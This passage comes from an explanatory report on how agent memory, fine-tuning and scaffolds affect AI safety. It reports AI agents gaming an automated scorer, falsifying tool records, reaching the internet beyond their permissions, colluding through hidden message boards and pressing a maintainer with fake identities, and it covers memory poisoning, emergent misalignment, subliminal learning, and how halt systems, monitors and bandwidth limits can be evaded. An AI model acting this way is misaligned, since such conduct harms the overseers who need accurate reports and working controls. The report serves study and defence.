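The developer can also run the job with and without the adapter, but a difference in the results shows only that something in the adapter is responsible. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, once experience is spread across weights, it is much harder to trace a single item or set an expiry date for it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) made some progress on reading adapters directly. It identified traits without the training data by comparing an adapter's numbers with directions that represent particular words in the base model. But a habit of skipping failed checks, unlike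 a fondness for owls, may have no obvious word to look for.

### Why readable notes go unread

The simplest reason is the volume of notes. The team of 100 research agents described earlier would write 500,000 tokens a day, or roughly 375,000 words, which would take one person 25 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Overseers therefore have to sample the notes or search them with software, and a harmful note may contain nothing suspicious to search for.

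Sometimes no single note in an assistant's memory is at fault. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that processed two authorised emails, one about a £15,000 severance payment and the other about a £25,000 payment. Its memory system summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant replied, "You will receive £20,000." Anyone reading both emails and the summary would have found little to object to.

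Notes can also become less accurate as an agent repeatedly rewrites them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may settle on a convoluted workaround and stop looking for a better one. The paper proposes converting the memory and a ledger of confirmed facts into vectors and measuring the distance between them. This should catch large changes, but losing the word "not" from one rule may barely move the vector. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that gradual drift may cause no detectable anomaly at any single step. It cites simulations in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but treats that number as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

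Outsiders can also plant notes in an agent's memory, which researchers call memory poisoning. An agent that reads emails and web pages may save something a stranger wrote to mislead it. *DriftGuard* reports that retrieval can repeatedly bring up such an entry during ordinary tasks, and that safeguards that check prompts and responses largely miss this. When the entry does damage, the user's request is harmless, and the attacker may have planted the entry long before.

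### Do agents get worse as their memories grow?

Counting an agent's mistakes over time isn't enough to test the effect of what it has learned, because its work may also be getting harder. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues had agents answer old emails from the energy company Enron, violations accumulated even for an agent with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse.

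They therefore froze the memory after every 200 interactions and gave the agent the same 40 harmless requests each time. They attributed a violation to the memory only if the agent behaved safely without it and the unsafe content matched something it had retrieved. Violations included leaking one patient's details to another and making promises without authority. With memory designs that searched widely through old material, violations caused by memory rose to between 30% and 50% of requests in simulated medical and university offices. With a design that kept only recent material, the rate usually stayed between 10% and 20%. Shuffling the order of past interactions didn't remove the trend, so the content of the memory seems to matter more than its order.

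These rates are too high to describe an ordinary office, because the researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot run and the model that judged the answers was too strict. In a sample that people also reviewed, the model attributed 161 violations to memory, and the reviewers agreed with only 81. But the model's errors didn't seem to depend on how much the agent had stored, so the upward trend is more reliable than the rates.

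Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran another test on coding agents that could access passwords and other credentials. Each agent had its own workflow note that could lead it to expose these credentials. The researchers kept this note unchanged and surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer history. Exposures increased with the amount of history in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the problem. A reviewer who approved the note when the memory was nearly empty would have had no reason to check it again, because the note had not changed.

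Learning from success can also weaken refusals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies over three rounds of ordinary bug fixing, then asked it to write harmful code.

| | Empty memory | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Produced working harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% |

The weights were the same throughout. The comparison was with an empty memory, so it doesn't show whether the strategies themselves caused the damage or whether any long text about coding would have done the same.

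Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) included the missing control, an agent with neutral memories, in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They stored a user's personal preferences, such as impatience or a dislike of spending, and gave the agent professional tasks where these shouldn't matter. Agents chose worse tool settings because of the preferences in 38–83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5–12% with neutral memories. So the content of the memory matters, at least in scenarios the researchers had refined to provoke this behavior. Filtering memories for relevance and warning the model in its prompt only partly fixed the problem.

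It may be better to intervene between retrieval and the answer. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the request and the retrieved entries before the model writes anything. It caught 97% of violations in the medical office and 98% in the university, though judging from its scores, roughly half its warnings were false alarms. Software could respond to a warning by dropping the suspect entries or answering without memory, so false alarms would do fairly little harm.

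### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Training can also weaken safety. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves on tasks they generated, and every model had become less safe. One computer-using agent lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

Training on one subject can change a model's behavior far beyond that subject. Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, may give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this effect emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers to open-ended questions from zero to 40.7%.

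*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families and sizes, even with rank-1 adapters, the smallest kind. Such an adapter has only 8,192 numbers for a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, so the size of an update is a poor guide to how much it can change a model's behavior.

It is still contested why a narrow lesson spreads so widely, but one experiment suggests that training draws on something already in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in the model's internal vectors that seemed to represent a kind of character. The researchers then repeated the harmful training while removing those directions from the vectors at every step.

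| During the harmful training | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 27.7% |
| Remove random directions | 27.5% |
| Remove the "persona" directions | 0.0% |

Adding the same directions to the untouched model made it misaligned without any training. This is strong evidence for the model studied, but a developer using the method has to know before training starts which directions to block.

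Changing the training schedule is a less promising remedy. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules and found none that taught the model the narrow task equally well while making its behaviour clearly better elsewhere. They also found that a model's activations on a test question before the training helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards, which could help testers choose what to test.

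None of these experiments used a month of mostly good sessions with one bad lesson. The invoicing adapter would probably do much less damage than training on a dataset full of bad advice. But a developer who tested it only on invoices wouldn't know whether it also made the model careless in other tasks, such as backups.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Reading the training data doesn't always reveal what a model will learn from it. Cloud and colleagues discovered what they called subliminal learning in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in this form:

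1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love a certain animal, and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Software discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student" model trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies. It never sees the instruction about the animal.
4. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal, most consistently when both derive from the same model, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that when the teacher's trait was a favourite colour, students sometimes came to prefer a related colour. A test for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss the effect.

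A partial explanation is that an instruction to love owls adds a particular vector to the teacher's activations, which slightly changes the numbers it generates, and the student learns to produce a similar vector. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), removing that vector's direction from the teacher's activations while it generated the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect.

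Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It was strongest at medium adapter sizes and disappeared when they trained all the student's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. They trained one student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT and then counted how often its answers mentioned wolves. The untrained model mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time.

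| System prompt during the test | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| The same as in training ("You are ChatGPT...") | 97.9% |
| None | 13.0% |
| "You are Qwen..." | 0.9% |

A tester who used the wrong prompt would have concluded that the student liked wolves less than usual. Nief and colleagues call the effect an artifact of LoRA, but it would still matter to a company that uses LoRA to teach its agents. Cloud and colleagues also found it in OpenAI models, whose fine-tuning method isn't public.

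Cleaning the data may therefore not be enough to remove the false lesson. Suppose the company deletes every session that mentions a skipped check and trains a new adapter on the old agent's other work. The new model could in principle still pick up some of the old habit if it has the same base. The experiments used simple preferences and data written entirely by the teacher, so nobody knows how likely this is with real work.

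### What deletion can undo

Deleting an adapter to undo one change restores the original weights, but it also removes everything else the model learned through it. Any notes, code or training data that the agent produced while using the adapter remain.

Deletion stops being clean if the company merges the adapter into the main weights and trains further. If the original weights are *W*, the adapter adds *BA* and later training adds a change *D*, the model's weights are now

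*W* + *BA* + *D*

Subtracting *BA* leaves *W* + *D*. But training produced *D* in a model that already contained *BA*, so nobody has tested *W* + *D*. *D* may also contain traces of the lesson if the later training used the agent's own work.

A change trained directly into shared weights has no separate part that can be deleted. The reliable way to undo it is to return to a copy of the model saved before the change and repeat all later training without the offending data. An alternative called unlearning takes less computation. It trains the model further until the unwanted knowledge or habit no longer appears in its behaviour. Tests can confirm that the behaviour has stopped, but not that the knowledge is gone, because knowledge can remain in a fine-tuned model after it stops affecting the model's behaviour. Like any other update, this extra training can also damage older abilities.

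An attempt to repair the Llama model shows how misleading a single test can be. Researchers left the weights unchanged and added a vector associated with honesty each time the model ran. The harmful training had lowered the model's score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%, and the version of the repair that scored higher on this test raised it to 79.4%. Yet that version still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 24.2% of the time, and the other version did so 20.8% of the time.

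### When does a safety test stop applying?

A safety test result applies to the combination of weights, scaffold and memory that the testers used. Changing any of them can change the result. In the test with credentials, for example, GPT-5.4 exposed them in at most 10% of tasks on one platform but in up to 30% on another.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how scaffolds affect safety scores, using 60,112 scored answers from six models. Two of the three scaffolds changed average scores by less than a point. The third, which splits a question among several workers, lowered them by 7.3 points. Much of this decrease may reflect a change in the test, because the scaffold usually removed the multiple-choice options before the workers saw the question.

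Some results differed greatly from the averages. On questions that test whether a model flatters the user, the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration. The study covered bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal, so it provides no direct evidence about how scaffolds affect dangerous actions.

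Nobody can test every configuration, so developers need to decide which changes require a new test. They need to retest after any further training, since even the smallest adapters can cause broad misalignment. They also need to retest after any scaffold change that affects what the model sees or can do, such as a different system prompt, a new tool or a new way of shortening the conversation.

Memory changes after almost every task, which is too often to test it each time. Repeating a fixed set of requests at intervals is more practical. The schedule that Al-Tawaha and colleagues used would add one test run for every five ordinary ones. Testing again when the memory gains a new source, such as incoming email, would also make sense. Some evaluators already include memory in their evaluations, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) compares models with and without accumulated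 experience.

When a model keeps learning in its weights, it is harder to keep tests up to date. If a company released a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, a model that took a week to test would be more than 30 versions old by the time the test finished.

### What the law counts as a changed model

The EU's AI Act treats later changes to a model differently depending on who makes them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count anything the original provider does to a model after the main training run begins as part of the same model's life. A provider that keeps training its model therefore doesn't create a new one, but it must keep the documentation up to date. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, the provider must also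 assess and reduce that risk continuously. The guidelines suggest combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

A company that modifies another provider's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the model's original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, the duties cover only the modification. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the threshold as a general presumption, with significant changes assessed case by case.

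Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so a customer who trained all its weights would need about 5 trillion more to cross the one-third threshold. Yet Nief and colleagues changed a model's favourite animal with only 10,000 short lists of numbers. The threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour.

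California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate only the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York took its definition almost word for word from California. Both laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves it to large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial.

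| | EU | California (in force) and New York (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer keeps training the model** | Same model, with continuing duties | New report only if the change is substantial |
| **A customer trains an adapter** | New duties only above a third of the original compute | Probably outside the law |
| **New scaffold or memory, same weights** | Doesn't count towards the threshold | Probably no new report |

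The entries for the American laws are interpretations of their wording, which no court has tested. New York defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold, so on this reading a customer with an adapter isn't covered. A developer could also make a long series of small updates without filing a new report if it judged each one separately.

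New York's law covers scaffolds to some extent. It excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software only if the model didn't contribute materially. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and it would be hard to assess that risk without considering the tools and memory that a model uses.

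New York's original act covered any model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, but Cooley reports that the amended version dropped this provision. A distilled model could therefore inherit a trait from a regulated model and stay outside the law, as long as its own training used less than 10²⁶ operations.

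## What does each arrangement mean for containment?

Containment means technical limits on what a system can reach, copy or change. Which limits work depends partly on whether the system keeps its abilities in weights or in notes, because weights take far longer to send. A developer can delete a harmful lesson only from copies it still controls.

### What an agent would need to continue elsewhere

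Suppose the invoicing agent tried to carry on working somewhere its company couldn't stop it. The company would have four things to contain.

| | What it gives the agent | How the company can contain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | The ability to reason and use tools | Restrict access to the files and limit outbound traffic |
| **Running process** | The work under way | Isolate it, and keep a way to stop it |
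| **Credentials and tools** | Access to email, payments and other computers | Grant few permissions, let them expire and revoke them early |
| **Stored state** | Plans, lessons and a record of the job | Separate the stores, check new entries and delete bad ones |

The agent wouldn't need to take all four. A new process can start from the weights and the notes, and a capable model can rewrite a simple scaffold. But the agent would need a computer to run on, and credentials or money to get one. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would need at least six B200 GPUs just to hold its weights. Without the notes, a copy would be as capable as the original but would have no record of the job.

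The agent could also leave its weights behind and have another model continue from its notes. If a commercial provider runs that model, the provider can close the account. If it is an open-weight model on a rented computer, the computer's owner would have to stop it. Either way, the new model might refuse the job or misinterpret the notes.

### How long weights and notes take to send

The time needed to send a file is

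seconds = 8 × size in bytes / speed in bits per second

A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter is 1 TB, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The table compares the model with other things an agent might send, assuming four bytes per token of text.

| What is sent | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
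|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion tokens of text | 4 TB | 8.9 hours | 370 days |
| Weights, a trillion parameters | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Weights, a billion parameters | 1 GB | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's main cache for 100,000 tokens | 89 MB | 0.7 seconds | 12 minutes |
| A rank-1 adapter for 300 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 | 5 MB | 0.04 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Notes, about 150,000 tokens | 0.6 MB | 0.005 seconds | 5 seconds |

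Limiting outbound traffic to 1 megabit per second gives a company three months to notice that something is copying its largest model, but only five seconds to notice that something is copying the notes.

Lowering the limit doesn't solve this, because notes are the same kind of data as an agent's ordinary output. Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens per second, or about 1.7 kilobits per second. At that speed the weights would take 150 years to send, but the notes would take 47 minutes. A busy service also can't set its total limit that low, because 10,000 agents writing at once need about 17 megabits per second, which is enough to send the weights in five and a half days. The provider therefore has to watch where the data goes as well as how much leaves.

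Notes are also less dangerous than weights because they do nothing until a model reads them, and a weaker model gets less out of them. In the banking test by Tablan and colleagues, Mistral Large did worse with Claude's notes than Claude did. Keeping the best weights secure therefore limits what someone can do with leaked notes. But a weaker model can still benefit a great deal, since those notes raised Mistral Large's score more than fourfold.

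If the billion-parameter core that Karpathy forecasts became good enough, its weights could be sent out in 2.2 hours under a limit of 1 megabit per second. In Altman's forecast, with a trillion tokens of context, the stored text would be harder to move than the model, although an agent could send just the most useful part. Adapters and saved vectors are small, but they generally work only with the model they were made for. If that model's weights are secret, lessons stored this way are easier to contain than written notes.

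### Where a scaffold can stop an agent

The network produces only text, so its actions have to go through other software, which can block them in several places.

**Tool permissions.** The harness can refuse a tool call or ask a person to approve it first. The invoicing agent might be free to draft invoices but need approval to send them. Permissions are harder to define for a general tool such as a command line, because one permission covers thousands of possible actions.

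**Network access.** The company can enforce network limits outside the environment where the agent runs code, so that the agent can't simply change them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stricter version. OpenAI designed its new controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

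The harness can hold back new memory notes until they have been checked, and it can keep each agent's notes away from other agents. Keeping notes separate matters when many agents run the same model, because shared notes would let them exchange plans without moving any weights.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system connected to every research workload that runs a model. The system stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system goes down.

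In 35 seconds, a gigabit connection can carry 4.4 GB, less than half a percent of the 1 TB model. Even a 1-megabit connection can carry the notes seven times in the same time. Stopping the run also leaves the notes in storage, where the next run may read them.

None of these controls shows what happens within one model call. The harness has access only to the prompt and the text the model returns, so a permission check can examine a request but not the reasoning behind it. A halt can interrupt a long answer between tokens, but it doesn't reveal what the model was planning. This gap becomes more serious as models do more reasoning without writing it down.

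OpenAI therefore also monitors the network's internal activity. Detectors run on every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Like other probes, these detectors find only what their builders trained them to detect.

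### If a system may update its own weights

When the weights are fixed, a company can stop an agent, delete its notes and restart it from the same weights the company tested. If the agent can change its own weights, the restart may load those changes too. Deleting a note also won't remove its lessons if an update has already trained them into the weights.

The company then has to control who can change the weights as well as who can read them. It could keep a tested copy where the agent can't reach it, save each update to a separate file, require approval from outside the agent before using that file, and keep training software off the computers that run the agent. It would also need to stop the agent from changing the training method or the tests used to choose which updates to keep.

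Frequent updates are harder to approve. A company could approve each monthly update to an adapter, but not each update in test-time training, which changes weights every 1,000 tokens. A safer rule for such frequent updates is to discard them when the task ends, as In-Place Test-Time Training already does between documents.

### The July incident at OpenAI

Agents had broken out of restricted environments before the much larger incident in July 2026. According to The Decoder, a METR report from May documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of these involved such escapes.

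OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it didn't intend to release. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that agents began reaching the public internet on July 8. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13.

Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through shared storage, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They attacked mainly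 to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

The agents didn't need to copy any weights, because every sandbox already had access to a capable model. They only had to share text. About 63,000 of the items were plain messages. If these averaged 200 bytes, they totaled 12.6 MB, which would take less than two minutes to send at 1 megabit per second.

Stored state mattered most for the scale of the attack. About ten hours after the message board appeared, the first agent there gave a newcomer a summary of its research, and the newcomer went on to hand out hundreds of assignments. Another agent posted credentials it had found, which made them available to agents in later tests. Some agents arranged for information to reach the board after their runs had ended. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability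 probably couldn't have, even with a very long run. This fits Leahy's prediction that AI systems would move much of their thinking into their surroundings, although OpenAI hadn't intended these agents to do so.

The shared messages are only part of the explanation. The first agents to get out on July 8 and 9 relied on their own skill and on weaknesses in the environment. The service that supplied the agents with software packages also contributed by connecting sandboxes that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

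The habit of leaving messages may have been partly in the weights. On July 5, after an earlier compromise, OpenAI took the affected storage offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had started a new message board. According to OpenAI's report, the research model had been training while agents were using an earlier board. A researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. But the investigators didn't study how training had shaped the behaviour, and an impossible task gives any capable agent a reason to look for help. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but made up only about 5% of the agents involved.

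Most of the evidence was readable, including the agents' raw chains of thought. One agent wrote, "We've found other agents!" But there was so much text that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to analyse it, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They found that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that agents had deliberately falsified. These were obvious small tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler falsifications. A log is therefore much more useful if the agent can't affect how the software records its actions.

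### Three other incidents

Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the models didn't technically escape, because Anthropic had given them internet access by mistake.

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, with some safety filters turned off. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, according to Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026). *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to approve it. AISI later published a study of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had behaved this way.

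On September 20, an OpenAI research model reached the internet from a restricted training environment. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. An unrestricted gigabit connection could send the whole 1 TB model in that time. This model's access was limited, so the comparison doesn't show how much it could have sent.

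| Incident | Part played by the weights | Part played by the scaffold and environment | Part played by stored state |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hacking skill, and perhaps a habit of leaving messages | A package service shared between sandboxes, and weak isolation | Allowed hundreds of agents to cooperate |
| Anthropic | Readiness to exceed the task | Internet access given by mistake | No clear role |
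| UK AISI, July | Readiness to exceed the task | Internet access given on purpose | No clear role |
| OpenAI, September | Skill at finding a gap | Incomplete network block and failed shutdown | No clear role |

The entries about weights are partly inferred from how the agents behaved. Still, limits on copying weights would not have prevented any of the four incidents, because the agents did the damage through their access to other systems. Better network limits could have prevented all of them, but UK AISI would have had to run a different test.

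### OpenAI's response

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restarted workloads one by one as they met new security rules. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

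The September escape led to a second pause. Training resumed on October 1 after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that models now train offline while OpenAI's strongest models attack the boundaries to find weaknesses. The attacking models found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

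Training offline keeps both weights and notes from leaving, which a speed limit can't do. It doesn't stop agents inside the company from sharing notes, so the tests of communication between tasks are at least as relevant to what happened in July as offline training is. OpenAI's customers also can't keep every agent offline. The invoicing agent has to send invoices, so its company must rely more on narrow permissions and monitoring.

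The 35-second halt helps only after a person or an automatic rule triggers it. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. In that hour, a gigabit connection could carry 450 GB, nearly half of the 1 TB model.

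In July, the delay was much longer. A security tool had raised an alert about the agents' activity on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 19, eight days after the Hugging Face intrusion began, OpenAI detected the suspicious activity that led it to the intrusion. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do. The July dates support this, since even the ability to halt the agents instantly would have made no difference until someone decided to use it.

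Detection has since improved, at least in a small test. OpenAI replayed situations in which a long-running internal model had previously misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitors caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees, but failed.
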